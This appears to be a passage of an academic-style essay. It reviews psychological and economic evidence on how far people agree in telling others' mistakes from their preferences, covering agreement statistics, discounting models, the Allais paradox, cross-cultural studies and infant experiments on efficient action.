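A defender of inborn assumptions can reply that testimony is just more behaviour, so the theorem covers it too. *Normative assumptions* considers whether a machine could avoid this problem by learning from a database of statements that people have labelled as lies or partial truths. But the labels are also human statements. A person who misleads others about their own values may also mislead them about their own honesty, and if different people do the labelling, the machine is only using some people's biases to assess other people's.

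This reply is correct, but the assumption it requires may be very small. Suppose Maya and Leo both assume that people tell the truth about such things four times out of five. When the neighbour says he wants to quit, Maya's probability that he likes smoking drops from 90% to 69%. If two equally reliable friends say the same, each with their own grounds for it, her probability drops to 12% and Leo's to less than 1%. A cynic who starts with Maya's prior but assumes that people lie about such things four times out of five would be 99.8% sure, after the same three statements, that the neighbour likes smoking. Assurances of honesty won't change the cynic's mind, because the cynic will take them for lies too.

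Yet Maya and the cynic disagree only about whether people usually tell the truth or usually lie about what they want. An observer born with the right answer, which is one bit of information, could learn a great deal more by listening. That one bit is far less than an inborn theory of rationality.

People might come to agree without any unlearned assumptions about minds. Children hear adults' verdicts, so they can learn to predict them, just as they learn which animals adults call dogs. Suppose a child hears "silly mistake" when someone puts salt in their tea, and "that's how he likes it" when someone puts chilli on ice cream. After enough examples, the child may be able to guess the next verdict and start giving such verdicts itself. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the child is predicting what people will say, not inferring what anyone wants. The child needs an inductive bias to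 extend the verdicts to new cases as adults do, but a general sense of which situations are similar might be enough.

I doubt copying explains everything, though. If each generation simply copied the one before, the judgements would drift as the sounds of words do, and societies with no contact would end up with very different ones. Copying also can't explain a judgement that children make before they understand what adults are saying.

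### Measuring agreement

Percentages are a poor guide to how far people agree, because two judges who guess will sometimes give the same verdict. Researchers therefore measure inter-rater agreement, which is how far independent judges (or "raters") agree beyond what chance would produce. The most common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₐ − P꜀) / (1 − P꜀)

Pₐ is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree, and P꜀ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Cohen calculated P꜀ by assuming that the raters gave each verdict as often as they really did, but at random.

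Suppose two raters judge whether 100 actions are irrational, and agree on 80. If each calls half the actions irrational, the agreement expected by chance (P꜀) is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If each calls 85% irrational, P꜀ is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and kappa is only 0.055 / 0.255, or about 0.22. In the second case, the raters agree that 75 actions are irrational. Each calls 15 actions "not irrational", but only 5 actions get that label from both, so there is little sign that the raters can pick out the same exceptions.

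Statisticians disagree about whether such a low figure is fair. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) describe three evaluators who classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trials randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04, because the evaluators put nearly all the trials in the "individual" category. In *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, Westover, Westover and Westover (2024) point out that raters may give most cases the same verdict because it is correct, and that Cohen's kappa does not allow for that.

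The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different model, in which raters guess only on hard cases. His formula for two categories sets P꜀ at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average proportion of "irrational" verdicts. Westover and colleagues accept the model but show that the formula is biased when agreement is moderate. They set P꜀ equal to the proportion of disagreements, since two people guessing between two options agree by luck about as often as they disagree. The choice of measure makes a large difference to the example:

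| Measure | Each rater calls 50% irrational | Each rater calls 85% irrational |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Gwet's coefficient | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Kappa of Westover and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A single figure for agreement about irrationality therefore means little unless we know how many cases received each verdict. Agreement also depends on which cases are chosen. Raters who see only obvious blunders will agree nearly every time, so their agreement reveals almost nothing about whether they distinguish mistakes from unusual tastes in the same way.

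### Agreement is not accuracy

In Gwet's model, raters are always right about easy cases, so all agreement beyond luck counts as knowledge. But raters can also agree because they make the same error.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked people to rate medical decisions and gambles that others had made under uncertainty. The raters understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. They also learned the outcome, and they rated the same decisions more favourably after a success than after a failure. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, replicated it with 692. In *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, 409 participants gave decisions with good outcomes an average rating of 4.79 and decisions with bad outcomes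 3.04.

Two people who hear that a patient died may agree that the surgeon's decision was bad, while two others who hear that the patient survived may agree that the same decision was good. At least one pair is wrong, because the same decision made on the same information can't be both good and bad. It is less clear that there is a similar standard for catching errors in judgements about what people want.

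### The inner rational agent

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without making those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they see no psychological basis for believing in such an agent. If no such agent exists, people who agree about what someone "really" wants may not be detecting any actual preference.

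In one of their examples, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were first given the mug and then said what they would sell it for valued it at $7.12. The gap seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Onlookers could agree that something had gone wrong without knowing what a mug was worth to the students.

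Another example concerns Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. Infante and colleagues imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all available information, but is otherwise just like Joe. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If reasoning doesn't determine whether health or enjoyment matters more, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent. Removing all of Joe's errors would then reveal no hidden preference.

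Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, replied in *On the Econ within* (2016). Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, so Hausman infers that these things matter more to him than sweets, without supposing that he has an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *‘On the Econ within’* that regret also depends on context. Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it when he is in the cafeteria. Asking him which Joe is the real one doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is.

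Thoma (2026) gives a better reply in *The precision fallacy*, although Thoma also criticises the economists' project. A person's corrected preferences can be the ones they ought to have, given their own desires and commitments, and need not already exist inside them. This makes sense of the idea that people can be mistaken by their own standards, but it doesn't always give an answer. Someone choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one near nature may never have decided how much each feature matters. Until they do, there may be no fact about which flat is better for them.

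On this view, onlookers can be right about a mistake whenever the person's wants on the matter are definite enough. Infante and colleagues accept some such cases. When energy suppliers sell exactly the same product at different prices, they think it reasonable to call paying more a mistake. They also allow that a model with two competing mental systems may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, which is how Leo sees his neighbour. But if onlookers agree that Joe really wants the fruit rather than the cake, they may just share the belief that health matters more than cake. The objection therefore undermines the use of agreement as proof of what somebody wants, but it leaves room for shared assumptions, and even makes them more important where there is no definite want to detect.

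### Telling inborn assumptions from acquired ones

Adults' agreement fits both explanations, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as studies of infants. Infants who don't yet understand speech can't have learned a judgement by being told it. But a six-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours watching people, so an early judgement is convincing evidence of an inborn assumption only if the infant has also had little relevant experience. Researchers can test this by showing infants actions that the infants can't yet perform, or agents unlike any they have met. If the judgement depends on experience, infants with more experience should do better, and a little training should help those who have none.

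If societies with little contact distinguish mistakes from preferences in the same way, one society's customs can't explain the agreement. But each society could still have learned the distinction separately from experience, because people everywhere get tired, trip and forget things.

Other species lack human language, and experimenters can control what a young animal sees from birth or hatching, which they could never do with a child. If an animal with no experience of agents had expectations about them, that would be strong evidence that such expectations can exist without learning. If humans' close relatives shared an expectation, that would suggest a common inheritance, although apes and monkeys also learn from experience. Not finding it in other animals would be weaker evidence about humans, who may have evolved it later.

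Researchers can use computer models to test more directly whether experience is enough to produce people's judgements of irrationality. They can train a model with no built-in assumptions about agents on the kind of experience a child gets. If the model comes to judge as people do, the assumptions need not be inborn, though children might still be born with them. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a better model, or one with richer experience, might have succeeded.

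Twin studies cannot settle whether a shared assumption is inborn. They estimate heritability, the proportion of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for, and an assumption that everyone shares produces no differences to account for. Nearly everyone is born with ten fingers, and many of those who have fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low even though it isn't learned. High heritability would not show that a trait is inborn either. Where all children have similar schooling, genes may explain much of the variation in how well they read, but they all had to learn to read.

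## How far adults agree

Armstrong and Mindermann say that people "often" agree when they judge others irrational, and their argument depends on this agreement. Researchers could measure it by showing many adults the same odd behaviour, recording how each person interprets it, and counting how often two people give the same interpretation. Few experiments do this. Most compare a group's average judgement with a model's prediction, and an average can look sensible even when the group's members disagree. If half a group thinks a boy loves broccoli and the other half thinks he slightly prefers chocolate, the average judgement is that he mildly likes broccoli, which nobody in the group believes.

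### Doughnuts on the way to lunch

The closest test is in Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Participants saw a simple map on which a character, Alice, walks to lunch. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop, and at the last moment she turns in and eats there. Another branch of the same shop is closer to her starting point, so she should have gone there if she wanted doughnuts, or kept walking if she wanted the café. Beth, who has similar tastes, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

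Evans and colleagues explain both walks by hyperbolic discounting, a theory of how people undervalue future rewards. In its simplest form, a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose k = 1 and each step is a day. Then $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days like $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. Someone who discounted by the same percentage every day would never reverse their choice, because the extra day's wait would reduce the value of the $110 by the same fraction whether it came now or in a month.

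The restaurants in the model have two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later, which lets a meal be tempting now and regrettable afterwards. Here is an example with invented numbers. A doughnut gives 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, while the café gives nothing on arrival and 20 a step later. The nearer doughnut shop is two steps from the start, the farther one three, and the café five by the short route or seven by the long one. With k = 1, the options feel like this:

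| Option | Value felt at the start | Value felt at the door of the farther doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 1.8 | – |
| Farther doughnut shop | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Café, short route | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Café, long route | 2.2 | – |

At the start, taking the short route to the café looks best, but once someone reaches the door of the doughnut shop on the way, the doughnut looks better. Alice is "naive", meaning she assumes her later self will weigh the options as she does now, so she expects to walk past the shop. Beth is "sophisticated", meaning she knows she will want the doughnut when she reaches the door, so she rules out the short route and picks the best remaining option, the long route to the café. If there were no long route, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, unless she liked the café enough to know she could resist.

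In the equations, both kinds of agent choose by noisy rationality after multiplying each reward by 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay. They differ only in how they predict their own later choices. The naive agent keeps the delay in its prediction, while the sophisticated agent resets it to zero. The delay will be zero when the agent makes the later choice, so only the sophisticated agent predicts correctly.

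To infer what someone wants, the model runs this process backwards with Bayes' rule. It calculates the probability, given the walk, of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, randomness and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). From Alice's walk it infers that either she chooses very erratically or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the list of possible planners is a normative assumption. The model can infer that Alice is weak-willed because Evans and colleagues included weakness of will in that list.

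Their three experiments tested whether people reason the same way. In the first, 120 participants saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the character had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier outings that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. On average, they gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting a change or enjoying a long walk. This is some evidence of a shared judgement, but the participants were rating explanations that Evans and colleagues had supplied, and the earlier outings had made the character's preference fairly clear.

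In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier outings, did not know whether the character was well informed, and wrote explanations in their own words. Of the 31 people who saw Alice's walk, one wrote that the temptation "was too much to fight", another that the character "did not know there was a closer location", and another that the character might prefer the second doughnut shop. For the 40 who saw Beth's walk, the map also showed a closed noodle shop on her route, so she might have been heading there without knowing it was shut. The same three explanations ranked highest for the model and the participants, but mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation. Without knowing what Alice wanted, many participants found a reason why her walk made sense, whereas those who knew tended to see a lapse.

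In the third experiment, 50 participants saw one character on three outings, eating doughnuts twice and going to the café once by the long route. They then said whether the character preferred doughnuts or the café. Under a model without time inconsistency, the character prefers doughnuts and the café trip can only be random noise. The full model gives a 59% probability that the character prefers the café, since someone who takes a detour around doughnuts probably regards them as a temptation. Fifty-four percent of participants chose the café.

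Evans and colleagues report this as a majority that matches the model, with a margin of 7 points either way. For 50 people, however, 7 points is one standard error, and the usual 95% margin is about 14. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 68%, so the result can't be distinguished from an even split. Agreement between participants was also very poor. With 27 people on one side and 23 on the other, two participants picked at random would agree 49% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would match.

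The match between 54% and 59% is also less impressive than it looks, because the first is a share of participants and the second is how confident a single observer should be. If all 50 participants had shared the model's assumptions and named the likelier answer, all 50 would have said the café. An even split could come from people who are individually unsure, or equally from two confident groups, one judging by the number of meals and the other by the detour. The experiment shows that many adults don't simply equate what a person chooses most with what they like most, but not that adults share an assumption about self-control.

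### Sweets and electric shocks

Adults agree much more about simpler choices. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), 85 students each received 47 cards. Each card showed bags of sweets and which bag somebody had taken, and the chosen bag always contained a particular sweet, X. The students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. Taking X alone when the other bag held four different sweets is strong evidence, but taking X with three other sweets when the other bag held just one is hardly any evidence, since almost anyone would do that.

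The predictions again come from a model of noisy rationality, in which the utility of a bag is the sum of the utilities of its contents. For example, suppose each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the person, and the observer starts with a 40% probability that X is worth 2. If the person chooses X over two other single sweets, the probability rises to 56%. If there is only one other sweet, it rises to 51%. If X comes in a bag with a second sweet and the alternative is a single sweet, it rises only to 45%, because the person may have wanted the second sweet or simply more sweets. If X is in both bags, the probability stays at 40%.

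The model's order and the students' average order had a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Jern and colleagues also report how individual students' rankings compared with the average, which few such studies do. The typical correlation was 0.90. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 between two students picked at random, which is high for a task with 47 items and no right answers.

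Half the students did the same task with electric shocks in place of sweets. The cards showed volunteers who had to accept one of several sets of shocks, and the students judged how well each volunteer tolerated shock X. Individual agreement with the mean fell to 0.76, which corresponds to a little under 0.6 between two students. Jern and colleagues grouped the 39 students whose rankings they kept. Ten seemed to judge how bearable X was in itself, and 13 seemed to judge whether X was the least bad of the shocks on offer. Another six followed a pattern that neither approach explained well, and the last 10 fitted no sizeable group. With sweets, 32 of 41 students had fallen into a single group.

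The two questions usually have similar answers for sweets but can have opposite ones for shocks. The clearest case is a volunteer who accepts four shocks, including X, to avoid a single different one. This suggests that X is very bearable, since the volunteer accepted it along with three others. But it is weak evidence about whether X is more bearable than those three, and the volunteer may just have dreaded the shock they avoided. The students' placements of this card had a standard deviation of 14.4 positions, the largest for any card, compared with about 13.6 for random placement among 47 positions. The students therefore showed no detectable agreement about the strangest choice in the set, the one an onlooker might most want to call a mistake.

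Strangeness alone was not the cause, because taking one sweet over four is just as odd, and nearly everyone put that card at or near the top (standard deviation 5.3). That choice has one obvious explanation: the person must really love X.

A smaller experiment in the same paper tested whether adults expect others to choose perfectly. If someone always takes the option they like best, seeing them repeat a choice gives an observer no new information. The 30 participants nevertheless treated repeated choices as stronger evidence of a preference. On average, adults seem to expect some unreliability in others' choices, much as is assumed under noisy rationality.

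In these tasks, the students did not have to judge whether anybody had made an error, and they had no information about which sweets people usually like. In ordinary life, observers do have expectations about what people like, and they may base them on their own tastes. Jern and colleagues point to a 2013 study by Yesim Orhun and Oleg Urminsky, who found that people's own attitudes towards political candidates influenced their guesses about other people's attitudes, even when those people had voted differently. Armstrong's evolutionary account predicts this kind of misreading. The finding also means that observers with different tastes begin from different priors.

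### When someone else has picked an option

Many choices come with a default, the option a person gets by doing nothing. Earlier experiments had found that people infer a weaker preference when someone accepts a default than when someone rejects one. For example, a diner who gets salad because it comes with every meal seems to care less about healthy eating than one who asks for it instead of chips.

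In *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, Liu, McKenzie and Schachner argue that people make this distinction only when the default supplies another reason for the choice. They showed 120 adults cartoons of children choosing between broccoli and chocolate. A star marked the bowl the parents had recommended, but the children could take either. The adults rated each child's preference on a scale from 1 ("like broccoli a lot more") to 4 ("like chocolate a lot more").

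Adults gave children who took broccoli on their parents' recommendation an average rating of 2.05. Children who took it when their parents had recommended chocolate averaged 1.43, where the lower number means a much stronger liking for broccoli. A child might take recommended broccoli out of obedience, but only a real fondness for it seems to explain taking it when the parents recommended chocolate. For children who took chocolate, the recommendation made no significant difference, with averages of 3.87 and 3.84. Adults apparently assumed that a child who takes chocolate wants it, whatever the parents recommended. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a finer scale, in case the ratings for chocolate had reached the end of the original one, and found the same pattern.

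These averages suggest that adults share a fairly subtle habit of reasoning, in which one good explanation for a choice makes another seem less likely. But they don't show how many adults reasoned this way. An average close to 2 could mean that nearly everyone thought the obedient child liked broccoli a little more than chocolate, or that half thought the child liked broccoli much more and half thought the child liked chocolate a little more.

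The habit also depends on knowing what parents recommend, which children obey, and how most children feel about broccoli. Liu and colleagues mention that a sample of seven- and eight-year-olds showed the reverse pattern, with the recommendation changing their inferences about chocolate but not about broccoli. They suggest that children may not see a parent's advice as a strong reason to eat something unappealing. If so, adults may agree about the broccoli partly because they have all learned how parents and children behave.

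### Disagreement about what counts as rational

Calling a choice irrational requires a standard of rationality as well as a view of what the person wants. People disagree about the standard even after experts have explained it to them.

The most famous dispute is about a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. A lottery has 100 numbered tickets, one of which wins. In the first choice, option A pays $1 million whichever ticket wins. Option B pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. In the second choice, option C pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11 and nothing on the rest, while option D pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on the rest. Many people choose A and D.

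The American statistician Leonard Savage regarded this combination as an error. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so they should make no difference. Without them the two choices are identical, so anyone who prefers A should prefer C. Savage called this rule the sure-thing principle. When Allais first put such a puzzle to him, Savage broke the rule, then changed his answer and said he had corrected a mistake. Allais disagreed, arguing that certainty is worth something and only option A offers it.

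In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky gave this puzzle to 29 people, then showed each of them an argument for the answer they had not given. Those who had followed the principle read Allais's argument for breaking it, and the rest read Savage's argument for following it. Breaking the principle was still the most common response afterwards. The sample was small and the money imaginary, but the result counts somewhat against the view that people share a standard of rationality and only need reminding of it.

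In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 participants, mostly students, six rules of rational choice, or axioms, and asked whether they wanted each rule to make choices for them. A rule they accepted might later decide which gamble they were paid for, so accepting one they disliked could cost them money. The participants then chose between gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people often break the rules on them. Those who broke a rule they had accepted saw the rule and their choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

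About 85% accepted any given rule. Only about 10% accepted rules that said the opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, take C over A", so they were not just agreeing to everything. Yet those who accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who did not. What they did when they saw the conflict depended heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Accepted the rule | Changed their gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict alone |
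|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best of three gambles is still the better when only it and one other remain | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| The same choice gets the same answer every time | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Mixing the same third gamble into both options does not reverse the choice | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Replacing a part that both options share does not reverse the choice | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
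| A gamble with better chances of beating every amount is the one to take | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The last three columns are shares of the conflicts. In the remaining few per cent, participants changed their gambles but still broke the rule. Across all six rules, participants changed their gambles to follow the rule in 47% of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and changed neither in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by the chooser's own standards.

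The rows for individual rules differ widely, which the overall figure doesn't show. Two randomly chosen conflicts over the first rule ended the same way about 65% of the time. For the fourth rule, independence, which is closely related to Savage's principle, the rate is about 36%. If an onlooker called every violation of independence a mistake, the chooser would agree only about a third of the time.

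Even a corrected choice may not show that the chooser saw an error. When Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version of their experiment online with 500 people, participants changed their gambles to fit independence in 31% of conflicts. They changed them just as often to fit the opposite rule, which makes no sense. Some participants were probably confused or inclined to follow rules.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time, comparing each rule with its opposite. They found good evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only the first two rules in the table. They then tested the first rule again with 451 new participants and confirmed the result, though the effects were smaller. They found no such evidence for the other four rules. In some cases this may be because there was so little to compare. The laboratory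 study had only seven conflicts with the opposite of the consistency rule, and eight with the opposite of the rule about shared parts. The doubt is more serious for independence, where Bayle and colleagues point out that their finding agrees with Slovic and Tversky's and with a recent replication that used real money. About four in ten of the replication's 147 participants broke the sure-thing principle before reading an argument, and about the same proportion did so afterwards.

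Bayle and colleagues suspect that complexity explains much of the difference between rules. Three of the four weaker rules involve combining probabilities, and people may fail to notice a violation even when somebody points it out. The last row of the table supports this: 90% of participants wanted the rule against taking a gamble that is worse in every respect, yet they left half of their own violations unchanged. So people can agree on a standard and still disagree about whether a particular choice meets it.

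All these participants were judging themselves, and people judge themselves more gently than they judge others. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. In 2015 Irene Scopelliti and colleagues described common biases to people and asked how prone they were to each, compared with the average American. Most thought they were less prone, and the size of the gap they saw had little to do with their intelligence. Armstrong's evolutionary account implies that the person being watched will usually agree with the onlookers. The blind spot suggests that they agree least when the verdict is "biased". For example, an anchored buyer may agree with an onlooker that anchoring is a bias but deny having been anchored.

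### Comparisons between cultures

Nearly all the participants so far were students or internet users in rich countries, and they might agree because they grew up with similar ideas. A few studies have tested other groups.

Clark Barrett and colleagues (2005) compared German adults with Shuar adults, who live by hunting and gardening in the Amazonian part of Ecuador. The participants watched two simple shapes move around a screen and judged whether they were chasing, fighting, courting, following, guarding or playing. The movements came from pairs of people who had been given one of these goals in a computer game, so each judgement had a right answer. Both groups did much better than chance. This is good evidence that people in very different societies read simple goals from movement in similar ways, though they could have learned to do so, since people everywhere have watched people and animals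 chase and fight. The task did not include anyone who failed at what they were trying to do.

Explanations of conduct vary more. In a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Miller asked Americans in Chicago and Hindus in Mysore, in southern India, to explain good and bad things that people had done. American adults more often mentioned character, while Indian adults more often mentioned circumstances and duties. In one case, a lawyer left his injured motorcycle passenger at a hospital and hurried to court, and the passenger later died. Americans tended to blame the lawyer's irresponsibility, while Indians tended to mention his obligation to be in court. Eight-year-olds in the two groups explained behaviour in much the same way, and the difference grew with age, as one would expect if people learn these explanations from the adults around them.

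Anthropologists have described communities in the Pacific, especially in Papua New Guinea, where people avoid explaining others' minds. They say that nobody can know what is in another person's heart, and they consider it rude to guess aloud. People who follow this rule may still guess in private, but the rule may affect their judgements. In 2016 Barrett and another group of colleagues compared how people in ten societies judged harmful acts. They found that people's judgements depended much less on whether an act was deliberate on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where such a norm exists, than in Los Angeles. The Fijian participants may have noticed the accidents but thought them a poor excuse. If so, they recognised that something had gone wrong but drew a different conclusion from it than most Americans would.

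### Clear goals and contested standards

No experiment described here directly measures how far people agree about irrationality. To measure this, researchers would need to show many independent judges the same varied set of actions, ask whether each was a mistake or an unusual preference, and report a chance-corrected measure of agreement, such as kappa, for each kind of case. The recent papers on defaults and on rules of choice don't do this. Even on the narrower question of whether people think they were mistaken to break such rules, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010.

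The indirect evidence suggests where adults are likely to agree. They usually agree about what someone wants when the goal is simple and one explanation stands out, as with the chasing shapes or the person who takes one sweet rather than four. They probably also agree about obvious failures, such as boarding the wrong train, because the goal is known and the action clearly fails to achieve it. Alice's walk looked like a lapse mainly to people who already knew she preferred the café.

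People agree less about how to pursue a goal or how to weigh one goal against another. Everyone in Allais's puzzle wants more money, but they disagree about whether certainty is worth a lower average payout. The person who eats doughnuts twice and avoids them once probably wants both pleasure and health, and observers split almost evenly over which matters more. Economists and psychologists have also found many of the best-known biases in choices about risk, delay and self-control. For these cases, Armstrong and Mindermann's premise that people's judgements often match has little support.

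## Infants expect efficient action

Before they can talk, infants seem to connect simple goals with the actions that suit them. The classic demonstration is an animation from *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995). A small circle and a large circle have a rectangle between them. The small circle moves towards the large one, jumps over the rectangle and stops against the large circle. Twelve-month-olds watched this repeatedly until they had largely lost interest, a procedure called habituation.

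The infants then saw two test clips without the rectangle. In one, the small circle made the same jump, although there was nothing left to jump over. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though infants usually look longer at something new and the straight line was the new movement. The straight approach did not revive their interest.

To test whether infants simply find jumps more interesting to watch, Gergely and colleagues showed a control group the same jump with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants saw needless jumps from the start. They then looked at the same two test clips for about the same time, so the jump was not more attractive in itself.

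In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely attributes the difference between the groups to how the infants interpreted the first clip. The first group saw the jump as a way to reach the large circle, so they expected an easier route once the obstacle was gone. The control group could not see the jump as a sensible way to reach anything, so they had no particular expectation. On this account, infants have an efficiency expectation, which means they expect an agent to take the easiest available route to its goal.

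*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports the same pattern at nine months, though six-month-olds did not show it in this task. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, 1999) found that infants interpret a shape's movement as goal-directed even when they have no evidence of how it started. This challenges the common view that infants apply such reasoning only to things that start moving by themselves, as animals do. *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008) extends the finding to a moving box and concludes that variable behaviour is the most important sign of a goal-directed agent.

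### Goal, means and obstacle

Csibra and Gergely, in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, call this way of interpreting actions the teleological stance. It relates an action, the end state the action leads to, and the physical constraints on getting there. An infant accepts the end state as the goal only if the action is the most efficient way of reaching it under those constraints. The infant does not have to assume that the circle wants or believes anything.

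If infants reason like this, they should be able to infer the action, the goal or the constraints from the other two. In the jumping experiment, they saw the goal and the constraints and predicted the action. Csibra, Gergely and two colleagues tested the other two inferences in 2003, again with twelve-month-olds.

To hide the goal, the researchers animated a chase without showing a capture. A small ball passes through a narrow gap between two barriers and leaves the screen. A big ball follows, but it cannot fit through the gap, so it goes around the barriers and leaves in the same direction. One group of infants then saw the scene with a wider gap. They looked longer when the big ball still went around the barriers than when it followed the small ball through. Another group saw the area that had been off screen, where the small ball now stopped. These infants looked longer when the big ball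 passed the small one and left than when it caught up with it. Both results make sense if the infants had worked out that the big ball was trying to catch the small one.

In the experiment with a hidden constraint, the small circle jumped on its way to the large one, but a screen covered the place where an obstacle might be. When the screen lifted, infants looked longer if there was nothing behind it. They had apparently inferred that an obstacle must be behind the screen to justify the jump.

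However, the two visible parts rarely determine the third exactly. Obstacles of many shapes would justify the same jump, and the test offered only an obstacle or an empty space. The infants expected something to be in the way, but nobody knows how precisely they imagined it. Goals are even less certain, because the jump would be perfectly efficient without any obstacle if the small circle's goal were to touch the highest point of its arc and then the large circle. Infants apparently either don't consider such goals or find them unlikely, and the expectation of efficiency alone doesn't explain why.

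### Six-month-olds and the height of a jump

Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, list three simpler explanations for the results of the jumping experiment. None requires infants to have a general idea of cost as something that comes in degrees. Infants might know a few rules about movement, such as that agents go straight to a goal when nothing is in the way. They might start with no expectations and learn during the experiment that this agent is efficient. Or they might learn only that it jumps just high enough to clear whatever is in front of it.

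Liu and Spelke tested 20 six-month-olds in each of three experiments. A red ball with eyes and a smile headed for a blue cone, and when a barrier dropped in front of it, the ball backed away and then jumped over. During habituation the barriers were 6, 5 and 3 units high, and the ball always jumped 3.5 units higher than the barrier. The test barrier was only 1 unit high, and the ball cleared it with either a low jump of 4.5 units or a high one of 9.5. Both jumps were curved, so a rule about straight lines can't distinguish them. The infants looked longer at the high jump, even though they had seen jumps of that height before and had never seen one as low as 4.5 units.

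In the second experiment the barriers were beyond the cone, so every jump was unnecessary. Infants looked at the high jumps for 11.2 seconds on average and the low ones for 12.8, which is not a reliable difference. The high jump was therefore probably not just more exciting, although the comparison between the two experiments depends somewhat on one infant. If the barrier's position made no difference, a difference between the experiments at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 4% of the time. That figure rose to about 8% when Liu and Spelke left out the infant with the unusually strong influence on the result.

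The third experiment showed infants the needless jumps from the second, then the test clips from the first, so the ball met a real obstacle for the first time during the test. The infants had never seen this ball act efficiently, so they couldn't have learned to expect efficiency from its behaviour. They still looked longer at the high jump. This result complicates the usual explanation of the 1995 control group, which is that infants who see needless jumps stop expecting anything from the agent. If six-month-olds do stop, they start again as soon as the agent faces a new obstacle.

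### What a goal is worth

An agent that takes the easiest route to a goal may still decide that the goal isn't worth the effort. In 2017 Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke tested whether ten-month-olds infer which of two goals an agent prefers from such decisions. *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by the same four researchers and two others, describes the method. The agent made a small effort to reach one goal but refused to make a medium effort. For the other goal, it made the medium effort but refused to make a large one. Then both goals were placed equally far away with nothing in the way, and the agent went to one of them.

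An agent should act only if the utility, the goal's reward minus the effort of the action, is positive. Suppose that low, medium and high effort are 2, 5 and 9. An agent that exerts 2 for the first goal but not 5 must value it between 2 and 5. If it exerts 5 for the second goal but not 9, it must value that goal between 5 and 9, so it should prefer the second. The infants looked longer when the agent chose the first.

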